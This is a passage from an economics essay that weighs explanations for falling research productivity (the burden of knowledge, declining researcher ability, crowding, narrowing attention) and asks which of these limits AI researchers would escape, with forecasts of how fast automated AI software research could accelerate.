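To check this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at Japan, which received few Soviet mathematicians. Teams publishing in Japanese journals also grew about 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), adds that the effect outside the United States isn't correlated with the number of Soviet scholars living locally. Because the job market for mathematicians is international, these results don't completely rule out competition, but they make it unlikely to explain the whole effect.

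The study is good evidence that more knowledge leads researchers to specialize more and work in larger teams. It doesn't measure whether each mathematician then produces less, which is the last step in Jones's argument and the one that matters for research productivity. Borjas and Doran found that output fell for the Americans most exposed to Soviet work, but they attribute the fall to competition. The Soviet results may even have helped some mathematicians, as Diaconis's story suggests.

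### The growing penalty for changing topic

A study by Hill and colleagues in *Nature* (2025) comes closer to measuring output. Benjamin Jones presented it at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in April 2026 (Jones 2026, *AI in Research & Development*). Hill and colleagues score each paper by how far it departs from its authors' previous work. A score near 0 means the paper draws on nearly the same material as before, and a score of 1 means the material is completely new to them. They then compare these scores with measures of the papers' impact.

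The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less likely their new work is to have a large impact. This penalty existed in the 1970s and was steeper in the 1990s and again in the 2010s. Patents show the same pattern.

The increase in the penalty for changing topic is better evidence for the burden of knowledge than the penalty's existence, which could have other causes. Some people change topic because their old work was going badly, and newcomers to a field may struggle to get attention however good their work is. Depletion alone would, if anything, shrink the penalty, because a researcher whose own field is running out of ideas should have more to gain by leaving it. But the penalty could also grow if fields became more closed to outsiders, and it would be hard to tell the two explanations apart with a measure based on impact.

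### Why AI might escape

In his talk, Jones compared humans with AI. He quoted Einstein, who complained in 1932 that knowledge in every science had grown deeper while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". A person can master only so much, so as knowledge grows, each person masters a smaller share of it. A large language model, by contrast, trains on almost all the text its developers can get. Jones pictures research as a corridor of closed doors, with each human expert working on one short stretch. In his view, a model trained on everything could combine ideas from anywhere along the corridor.

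AI also avoids the problem of passing knowledge on to new researchers. Every human researcher has to train individually and eventually retires, but a company can train a model once and run thousands of copies.

In the equation for β, the burden of knowledge slows research because what newcomers learn grows more slowly than what there is to know, so m is smaller than k. If each new model could absorb everything discovered since the last one, m would equal k and the term w(k − m) would disappear. This would be a slope effect, a change in how fast research gets harder, whereas the earlier calculations about a better searcher mostly gave level effects. In the earlier example, after three doublings of technology, an AI that covered the whole field would have 2.8 times the output of a human who covered 35% of it. That advantage would grow by another 41% with each further doubling.

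Jones's evidence for AI's breadth is weaker than the argument, however. His examples include GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people had previously known, and the protein predictor AlphaFold. As he points out, both are specialised programs that learned from a limited set of relevant data. They show that AI can search a narrow area far faster than people can, but not that reading everything helps. Better evidence would be a general-purpose model making discoveries that draw on a combination of fields no single person has mastered.

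Jones doesn't expect a radical acceleration in any case. Most research projects involve many tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. By his calculation, an AI that did half of the tasks instantly and for free would only double the speed of research, because people would still have to do the other half. He does expect research teams to get smaller as AI fills the gaps in what their members know. If human teams shrink in the fields that use AI most, that would support his account of why teams grew. AI may also have limits, since it could read a field's literature and still be unable to do good research in it.

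### Does knowledge have to pile up?

The burden may not grow as steadily as the model implies, partly because new theories sometimes replace old ones. For well over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with Ptolemy's system, in which planets moved on small circles that themselves moved around larger ones. The system took years to master, but students no longer had to learn it after Kepler worked out that planets follow ellipses around the sun. Jones accepts that such revolutions could reduce the burden, as could better teaching.

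New discoveries don't usually seem to replace old knowledge completely, though. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics because it works very well at everyday speeds. And anyone who wants to overturn a theory usually has to understand it first, to show where it goes wrong, so the benefit of not having to learn it goes to later generations. New Things Under the Sun argues that researchers may need more and more knowledge as long as new discoveries don't displace all of the old, and that the evidence supports this as a general rule, though probably not an absolute one.

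Physics offers a partial test of this view. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked physicists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and pick the more important one. New Things Under the Sun reports that the physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was transforming the subject, and thought less of later ones. The burden of knowledge could explain this pattern if the revolution reduced the burden and it then built up again, but so could depletion, if quantum mechanics opened up new ground and physicists then used up the easy parts. In chemistry and medicine, scientists preferred discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century.

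A better objection is that tools let researchers benefit from knowledge they never had to learn. A biologist, for example, can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. So the burden depends only on how much a researcher has to understand personally, which could grow much more slowly than humanity's total knowledge. In the equation, better tools reduce k.

This probably makes the burden much lighter for people who build on a mature technology. It helps less for those trying to improve the technology itself, since an engineer who wants to fit more transistors on a chip has to know how chips work. Tools also improved throughout the period Jones studied, so his data already include whatever help they gave, and inventors still became more specialised.

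New fields could also ease the burden, because a young field has little accumulated knowledge of its own. Jones's model excludes this possibility by assuming a fixed number of fields, all of which get deeper as the economy's overall technology advances. But young fields don't look easy to enter in his data. Biotechnology was fairly new at the time, yet its patents had 2.75 inventors on average, more than any other category except drugs. Computer hardware patents also had more inventors than the overall average of about two. People who start a new field may need knowledge from several old ones.

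Finally, the same trends might come from badly run institutions. If grant committees prefer established scientists and safe projects, young researchers will spend longer in training and stick to narrow topics, whether or not there is more to learn. That may well be happening in universities. But companies own about 80% of the patents in Jones's data, and teams grew under every type of owner he looked at, including individual inventors. It's also hard to see why grant committees would have started treating integral equations differently from commutative rings in 1990. The choice between these explanations matters less for AI than for science policy because both are human limits, although an AI that depended on the same committees for funding would escape only the burden of knowledge.

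### How much of the fall it could explain

There is good evidence, then, that the burden of knowledge has been growing. It's much less clear that this explains most of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Longer training can't explain much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. If the age at which inventors start work had risen by 0.66 years per decade since the 1930s, they would have lost between four and five years by the 2000s, or about 13% of a 35-year career. Even if those would have been their best years, the loss is tiny compared with the fall in productivity.

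Specialisation could matter more, but it would need a very large effect to explain the whole fall in research productivity. In Jones's model, team size is roughly the inverse of the share of the field each member covers. Teams grew by 35% between 1975 and 1999, which implies that each inventor covered about 26% less of the field. US research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so it fell by a factor of about 3.6 over the same period. For specialisation to account for all of that, w would have to be about 4.3, meaning a researcher who covered half as much of a field would produce only about a twentieth as much. If w were 1, so that covering half as much halved their output, specialisation would account for a little under a quarter of the fall, measured in logarithms. Jones doesn't estimate w.

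Even the estimate of a quarter is right only if the burden of knowledge caused all the growth in teams. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the Soviet effect accounts for about 24% of the growth in Soviet-rich subfields, since teams there grew by 33% in total and the extra growth was 8%. This leaves out any growth in knowledge that affected all subfields equally, so the burden's full share may be higher. On the other hand, mathematicians need little equipment, and in fields like physics the cost of shared machines probably explains more of the growth. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that researchers may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one.

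But team size could understate how far researchers have specialised. A patent names its inventors, but not the people who built their tools or wrote the papers they relied on. Jones's model also assumes that forming and running a team takes no time or money, which is unlikely for a team of thirty specialists. So the burden could account for noticeably more than a quarter of the fall, but it would account for most of it only if there were a strong effect that nobody has measured.

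Patent counts are also a problem for the view. Jones cites older studies in which patents per researcher were falling, and argues that the burden of knowledge could explain the fall. But Fort and colleagues found that US firms' patents per dollar of R&D rose from 1977 to 2017, a period that includes nearly all the years in which Jones found inventors becoming more specialised. The average patent may have become less valuable, which would reconcile the two findings. If it didn't, either specialisation didn't reduce inventors' output by much, or something else more than offset the reduction.

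A more direct test would compare research productivity across fields. If the burden is the main cause, productivity should have fallen fastest, for a given amount of progress, in the fields where the knowledge researchers need grew fastest. Jones compared team size, specialisation and age across fields, but not productivity. Without that comparison, most of the fall could still come from depletion, or from other human causes such as a decline in researchers' average ability as their numbers grow.

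## The view that ability, crowding and shared attention explain the fall

Between 1960 and 2017 the number of researchers in the United States rose about sixfold. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already, the newcomers would have been weaker on average. Output per researcher would have fallen even if there were as many good ideas as before and researchers didn't have to learn more to find them. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers roughly halved over the period.

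### Weaker recruits

Ekerdt and Wu define researchers as college graduates in scientific, engineering or related jobs who mainly do research or development. Researchers grew from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017 because higher education expanded. The share of graduates who worked as researchers fell from 5.6% to less than 4%, so research didn't become less selective among graduates. But graduates became a much less select group as they grew from 10% of the labour force to 37%.

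No direct record of researchers' ability covers the whole period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, a person's pay is their ability multiplied by the going rate for a unit of ability. Average pay doesn't show whether ability has fallen, because the going rate changes too, so they look at the spread of pay. If a profession that used to take only very able people starts taking less able ones as well, the gap between its best-paid and worst-paid members should widen. Pay did become more unequal, both among researchers and among other graduates, and Ekerdt and Wu use the model to calculate how much weaker the newcomers must have been to produce the change.

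Ekerdt and Wu use job moves to identify borderline researchers, assuming that people who switch between research and other graduate work found the choice close. In survey data from 2013 and 2015, researchers who stayed in research earned about 6% more than those who switched. In other graduate jobs, the switchers earned about 17% more than the stayers. Borderline people therefore seem to be weaker than the typical researcher but stronger than the typical graduate in another job. This implies that taking a smaller share of graduates into research made researchers slightly better, but colleges' broader intake outweighed that gain.

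Overall, the model gives a 48.9% fall in average ability. The paper is now among the American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles*, and in the supplement to that version, dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% for the slightly longer period from 1960 to 2021. Both figures work out at about 1.2% a year. (The 2024 draft gives 0.86%, which is the total divided by the number of years, without compounding.)

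Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for weaker recruits by dividing research spending by graduates' average pay, but this works only if graduates' average ability stays the same. Suppose a unit of ability costs $100,000 a year, and the average graduate goes from having one unit to having half a unit, so average pay falls to $50,000. A budget of $1 million buys ten units of ability both times, but dividing it by average pay gives ten researchers at first and twenty later, as if research effort had doubled.

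The fall in ability matters for forecasts because it stops once the share of people who do research stops rising, whereas depletion continues for as long as technology advances. In Ekerdt and Wu's example, technology grows at 1.5% a year and the number of researchers at 2.6%. If λ is 1 and ability is constant, β is 2.6 / 1.5, or about 1.7. If ability instead falls by 1.2% a year, research effort grows at only 1.4%, and β is about 0.9. In the growth model they use, long-run growth in income per person equals population growth divided by β. With the population growing at 1% a year, the lower β raises long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

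With the 2026 estimate of ability, long-run growth would be about 1.9 times as fast. That figure assumes the number of researchers grew 2.6% a year, but a sixfold rise over 57 years is a little over 3% a year, which would make long-run growth only about 1.6 times as fast. If technology grew steadily while the number of researchers rose sixfold, output per researcher fell sixfold. Weaker recruits would explain a factor of two, and everything else would have to explain the remaining factor of three.

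The supplement also has evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Two large American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, gave young people an aptitude test and then followed their careers. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while the scores of people in other jobs did not shift this way. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 40% fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year and type of patent. This comparison is less convincing because, as Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge, the newer inventors may just have had less experience, and the burden of knowledge may have changed how much experience helps.

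The biggest uncertainty is whether weaker recruits caused all of the increase in pay inequality, as Ekerdt and Wu assume. Pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, so other forces probably contributed. If those forces also widened the spread of graduates' pay, ability fell by less than half. Ekerdt and Wu reply that other influences could equally have narrowed the spread, and that their model agrees with independent research on graduates. Carneiro and Lee, for example, calculated that the extra pay graduates earn would have been about 30% higher if graduates' average ability hadn't declined between 1960 and 2000, compared with 32% in Ekerdt and Wu's model.

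So the halving is uncertain, but some decline in ability seems likely. That decline wouldn't apply to copies of an AI model, which are all equally able.

### Crowding

Researchers can also duplicate one another's work, even if every recruit is as good as the last. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one to test without knowing what the others have picked. Some will pick the same idea, and this happens more often as researchers join the field.

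| Researchers | Different ideas tried | Ideas per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 87 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

Going from 10 researchers to 20 nearly doubles the number of ideas tried, as if λ were 0.93. Going from 100 to 200 adds only 37%, as if λ were 0.45. So a field may not have a single value of λ, because λ depends on how many researchers there are for each idea worth trying.

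In this example, crowding comes entirely from poor coordination. If the 100 researchers divided the ideas among themselves, they would try all 100 instead of 63. Real researchers often can't do that, because companies keep their projects secret and scientists compete to publish first. To that extent, institutions cause crowding. But it can also come from the work itself. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra researchers can't start the later steps early. This would hold back any kind of researcher, including copies of an AI.

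There is very little evidence about the value of λ. Economists often set it to 1 and try a lower value as a check. Long-run data mostly reveal the ratio of λ to β, and Ekerdt and Wu point out that crowding and growing difficulty have equivalent effects on long-run growth, so halving both exponents leaves the long-run forecast unchanged. The value of λ matters much more if the number of researchers rises suddenly. Ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only 5.6 times as fast if it is 0.75 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.5.

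To measure λ, economists would need a sudden change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to the supply of ideas. The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States comes fairly close. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics, which could indicate severe crowding. But university jobs were limited, so the mathematicians may have been competing for jobs rather than to prove the same theorems. The newcomers also brought unfamiliar results, so the supply of ideas changed as well.

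Crowding could explain a noticeable part of the fall in research productivity, but it would explain most of it only if λ were very low. In the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. With that rise in effort, crowding alone would cut output per researcher by a factor of 2.2 if λ were 0.75, and by a factor of 4.8 if λ were 0.5. To account for the whole 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips, λ would have to be zero, meaning that the extra engineers added nothing.

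Crowding is separate from the fall in average ability, although both come from having more researchers. If the population doubles and the same share of people do research, average ability stays the same but crowding gets worse. Ekerdt and Wu also argue that crowding doesn't make researchers' pay more unequal, so it shouldn't distort their estimate.

### Shared attention

Crowding gets worse when researchers favour the same ideas. If 90 of the 100 researchers in the example chose among the ten most fashionable ideas, and the other ten chose among the remaining 90 ideas, they would together try only about 20 ideas instead of 63. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that computer science has been moving in this direction.

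They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. To measure attention, they took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract (those prominent there but rare in other abstracts) and counted how many papers featured each word. They calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts, which is 0 if every word gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few words get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. By 2025, the coefficient had reached 0.33.

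Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues also found that researchers had switched their main area between AI, computer systems and theory about 919,000 times since 1990, and that 54% of those switches were into AI.

Lu and colleagues count the ideas in use by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun enters the count once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and leaves after failing that test for three years in a row. The count grew after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer. Each time it rose towards a higher ceiling than before and then dropped below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer, and the count has already begun to fall in the period since large language models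 took off in 2022. They report a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in finding the shapes of proteins, cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold.

This explanation assumes, like Weitzman's model, that new ideas are combinations of old ones. A field that abandons its unfashionable ideas therefore has fewer to combine, and losing 30 ideas out of 100 removes about half of the possible pairs. This is a kind of depletion, but researchers cause it by converging on the same topics, and they could in principle return to the ideas they abandoned.

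Lu and colleagues blame institutions such as peer review and hiring. They simulated a rule, adopted by several AI conferences, that requires authors who submit more papers to review more. In the simulation, the most prolific authors gained more say over which papers got in, and the accepted topics narrowed. Lu and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a prediction because the simulation is highly simplified, with topics that vary in only two dimensions and settings chosen by hand.

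Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary words long before 2017, so the count could easily miss the most important idea of the period. It also treats the name of a new dataset as an idea if enough papers mention it. Lu and colleagues get similar results when they count phrases instead of single nouns, which helps to catch new ideas named with old words but still counts dataset names. A falling count could also mean that researchers have agreed on what to call things.

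The data after 2022 are also thin, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The papers end in 2025, and a noun passes the test only if it appears in two consecutive years, so 2024 is the last year that can be tested. A noun that left the count in 2024, after failing the test for three years, last passed it in 2021, before ChatGPT. The recent downturn may therefore be mostly the tail of the previous cycle. Without that downturn, the evidence within computer science that each breakthrough is exhausted faster comes mainly from comparing AlexNet with the Transformer.

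A more basic limitation is that the study measures variety, not progress. AI has improved very quickly since 2017, while attention was narrowing, so concentrating on one approach may have been a good decision. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but worry about whether enough variety will survive to produce the next breakthrough. That worry about the future is reasonable, but narrowing attention doesn't explain much of the past fall in research productivity. Their measure of concentration hardly moved between 1990 and 2017, and research on computer chips became less productive throughout that time.

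### Ideas that don't become growth

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas are as easy to find as ever, but that markets have become worse at turning them into growth. Plant breeders, for example, might develop better seeds every year that farmers never buy. Crop yields would then stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would show a fall in research productivity.

The main evidence is Fort and colleagues' finding that patents per dollar of R&D have risen since 1977. The essay puts the rise at about 50% for the average firm, though the figures vary so much that they can only rule out a large fall. Fort and colleagues also found that firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D as they did in 1977. They used a measure by Kelly and colleagues that counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later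 ones. But the average patent has become less valuable to its owner, judging by how much a company's share price moves when it receives one.

The essay's explanation is that better firms no longer win as much business from worse ones. Decker and colleagues found that productivity within the average US firm has grown about as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share. Suppose one firm makes 100 units per worker, another makes 200, and they have equal shares of the market. If both improve by 10%, average productivity rises by 10%. But if the better firm's share also falls from 50% to 45%, the average rises by only about 6%, even though neither firm has become worse at innovating.

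Akcigit and Ates trace nearly all of the decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders, which they describe as knowledge spreading more slowly between firms. If they are right, part of the cause could be that the leaders' knowledge has become harder to absorb, which would bring back the burden of knowledge as an explanation. The *Asterisk* essay rejects that interpretation because firms could fail to catch up for other reasons, such as regulation or the market power of established companies, though it doesn't say which.

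The patent results are compatible with Ekerdt and Wu's finding that newer inventors produce fewer breakthroughs, even though both use the same measure of breakthroughs. Ekerdt and Wu adjust for the year of each patent, so their comparison would miss a rise in breakthroughs that affected all inventors equally.

The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is partly about whether to measure ideas by patent counts or growth rates. If firms get as many patents per dollar as ever, but each patent improves a larger stock of technology by a smaller percentage, ideas are no harder to find by patent count but much harder to find by growth rate. Fort and colleagues relate growth in a firm's sales per worker to growth in its patents. If that relationship holds, a firm has to keep increasing its number of patents, and so its R&D, to keep growing. That is largely what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas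 getting harder to find.

The rest of the argument is about market institutions, and it applies to some fields much better than others. Corn yields depend on what farmers plant, so slow adoption could affect them. But a drug counts as new when regulators approve it, before it is sold, and research productivity still fell fivefold by that measure. Market failures can't explain the fall in research productivity for chips either.

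Even for the economy as a whole, weaker markets explain the slowdown in growth better than they explain the 41-fold fall in research productivity, because most of that fall comes from the rise in research effort. If researchers were as productive as ever and each idea were still worth as much, markets would have to be about 40 times worse than they were at turning ideas into growth.

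## Which limits AI researchers would shed, and what that does to a forecast

AI research would escape some of the limits on human research, keep others, and face a few that humans don't.

### Learning time and memory

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the cost is spread across all its copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips a company uses to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. At first, a copy may get much less done than a person. If it needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand experts.

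AI researchers could also learn far more than any person can. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI spending the equivalent of a million years on an area of mathematics that is only five years old.

But a model lacks whatever anyone discovers after its training ends. This problem gets worse as research speeds up. If software doubles in efficiency every month and training takes three months, a new model starts work three doublings behind. Forethought suggests developers could respond by shortening training. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model.

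An AI model can also read new papers while it works, but only as much text as fits in its context window. Most of the literature won't fit, and some of what is left out may turn out to be important. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, study this trade-off in a growth model where AI filters existing knowledge and people turn what remains into new ideas. Too little filtering leaves people with more material than they can absorb, while too much removes material that would have proved useful. In part of the range between, which Mi and colleagues call an "AI trap", faster AI progress makes research less productive. Their model assumes that only humans have new ideas, so it doesn't describe fully automated research, but an AI researcher with a finite context window would face a similar trade-off.

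The burden of knowledge therefore disappears for AI only if retraining and reading keep pace with discovery. Otherwise, part of the burden remains in β.

### Ability

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that human recruits got weaker as their number grew. Because copies of a model don't get weaker in this way, MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ would be closer to 1 for AI than the 0.75 they assume for humans.

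This makes a large difference to their forecast. They ask how much research effort would have to grow for the world to make a century of technological progress in a decade. With λ at 0.75, progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort, and effort then has to grow 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that is roughly a 620-fold increase. With λ at 1 and the same difficulty exponent, the initial jump is tenfold and the yearly growth 30%, so a 140-fold increase would be enough.

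However, crowding could also keep λ below 1 for AI. The value of 0.75 is assumed rather than measured, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.75 and 1 comes from ability.

### Whether copies have the same ideas

Identical copies of an AI researcher are equally able, but they may also make the same mistakes. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this a severe limitation of today's systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

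Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested how varied AI's ideas are. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle behind each one, and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about it. They invited the preprints' authors to rate AI hypotheses about their own puzzles. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

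The 19 models that answer without reasoning first tended to propose similar hypotheses, while the hypotheses from the seven reasoning models were about as varied as those from the human authors. This finding comes from comparing the wording of the hypotheses, not from the scientists' ratings. It suggests that sameness isn't a permanent feature of AI. But human authors supplied the puzzles, so the study doesn't show whether AI would choose varied questions. The reasoning group also combined seven different models, whereas a company might run a million copies of one.

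All 26 models also hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those papers no model did. Bao and colleagues think one cause may be that scientists rarely publish negative results, so models see few of them in training. Running more copies wouldn't fix a shared gap like this.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside science, covering college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and ways to solve problems between people. It found blind spots that persisted across 66 models, and the human ideas in them did as well as other ideas or better.

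Less variety doesn't always mean worse results, though. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI's ideas for new products were more alike than people's, yet seven times as likely to rank among the best 10%. The lack of variety is less of a problem for a company that needs one good product than for a research field, which has to keep finding new ideas after the obvious ones are gone.

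The problem is also easy to miss, because evaluators usually score novelty one idea at a time. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found repetition in a much smaller set when it asked one model, Claude Haiku, for a single research direction for each of 24 AI researchers.

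AI copies could coordinate better than people, because they can all consult a list of what the others are trying. In the earlier example of 100 researchers choosing among 100 ideas, such a list would prevent all duplication. But if the model only comes up with 40 of the ideas, the list helps the copies cover those 40 sooner, and adding more copies won't produce the other 60. Trammell expects developers to overcome this limit eventually, since they can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

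### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even varied and well-coordinated researchers can't do everything at once. Trammell gives the example of trying to lower production costs at a robot factory. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Training runs are limited in the same way, since many of their computations depend on earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time but don't make each run finish sooner.

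Trammell therefore adds a new quantity to the usual model, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work and combine the results. Examples include better simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort counts only up to the limit this technology can handle. Replacing human researchers with AI ones would probably raise that limit sharply, because AIs can share code, records and even their exact state of knowledge. After that, the limit would rise only as fast as the technology improved.

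If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates, but less steeply than those forecasts predict. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation could raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

The standard equation has no such limit, which matters a lot when effort rises by a huge factor. With λ at 0.75, ten million times the effort makes progress about 180,000 times as fast. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits the point to Trammell, gives an alternative in which progress depends on the logarithm of effort. Both versions give the same response to a small change in today's effort, but in the logarithmic version, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times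 as fast. Historical data come from much smaller changes in effort, so they can't show which version is right.

### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

AI may also take over only some of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much the tasks left to humans would limit progress. Suppose humans do the tasks that account for two thirds of the cost and machines do the rest. If the machines became infinitely good, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. This comes from two factors of 1.5 multiplied together, one from the machine tasks no longer taking any time and the other from spending the money they used to cost on the human tasks.

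Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over human tasks. The table shows the upper limits that Jones's formula implies when machines are infinitely good at the tasks they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Most that progress could speed up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

These ceilings are generous, because they also assume perfect microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment. If AI made only half of the existing machine tasks infinitely productive and took over no human tasks, progress would speed up by 44%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling of the same form for unlimited computing power. If bottlenecks were as strong as in Jones's example and humans still had to do a tenth of the tasks, total research capacity could never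 exceed a hundred times what humans could do alone.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how the tasks combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include physical work and equipment, but they assume that enough thinking can make up for a shortage of these, and vice versa. Under that assumption, the only effect of physical constraints is that a tenfold speed-up initially needs about 3.7 times as much extra thinking. Jones uses something close to a harmonic mean, in which the weaker inputs dominate. If two equally important inputs start at 1 and one of them improves without limit, their harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

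Jones bases this choice on his earlier study of research teams with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found bottlenecks of about this strength in the median field. That study compared teams with different people in them, so it shows how people's contributions combine, and AI and human work may combine differently. His other, more direct argument is that computers do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't improved by anything like that factor.

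Jones accepts that AI could speed up progress enormously in fields like pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects much less in drug development or particle physics. The ceiling on the speedup also rises quickly as AI takes over the last tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation spreads fast enough. Their simulation produces it within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether automation will stall with only some of the tasks done by AI.

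### The feedback loop on fixed hardware

Suppose AI can do every task in AI software research and the number of chips stays the same. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two researchers.

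If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, successive doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If those two doublings instead take three papers and 4.5, the times are two months, then one and a half, then just over one. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

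When the hardware is fixed, S grows in proportion to A in the idea production function. With λ at 1, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The following round numbers illustrate the effect of human limits and are not measurements.

Suppose data on human researchers give a β of 1.25. Then r is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If 0.45 of that 1.25 comes from the burden of knowledge, and AI researchers escape it completely, their β is 0.80, r is 1.25, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

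| Doubling | Time taken if r = 0.8 | Total time if r = 0.8 | Time taken if r = 1.25 | Total time if r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 5th | 2 months | 7 months | 17 days | 4 months |
| 10th | 5 months | 2 years | 9 days | 6 months |
| 20th | 27 months | 14 years | 2 days | 7 months |

Taken literally, the faster case reaches infinity in just under eight months, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that growth of this kind in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve well before then, but that nobody knows when this would happen for AI research. Even in the slower case, software would become about a hundred times as efficient in the first year.

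Both cases use the same human data and differ only in how they interpret it. In this example, AI researchers would reach r = 1 if the burden of knowledge made up a fifth of β. In the rough calculation from patent teams, the burden accounted for a little under a quarter of the fall in US research productivity, and a similar share here would put r barely above 1. But that calculation covered the whole US economy, and researchers may have less to learn in a field as young as AI. AI researchers could also face growing difficulties of their own, such as a literature that outgrows their context window, which would raise β again.

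Weaker recruits call for a different correction because they affect the measure of effort. If software has improved by 24% a year while the number of researchers grew by 20%, dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.2. But if the newcomers were weaker on average, so that effective effort grew by only 15% a year, r is 1.6. Each doubling would then take 23% less time than the last, rather than 11% less.

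The correction could also go the other way. AI has become a prestigious and very well-paid field, so its newcomers may be stronger than its earlier researchers. If effective effort grew by 30% a year, r would be 0.8. Forethought mentions changes in researchers' average quality as one reason to treat existing estimates with caution. A forecaster who makes both corrections must also avoid double counting, since newcomers who know a smaller share of their field could easily look like weaker recruits.

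### Level effects and slope effects

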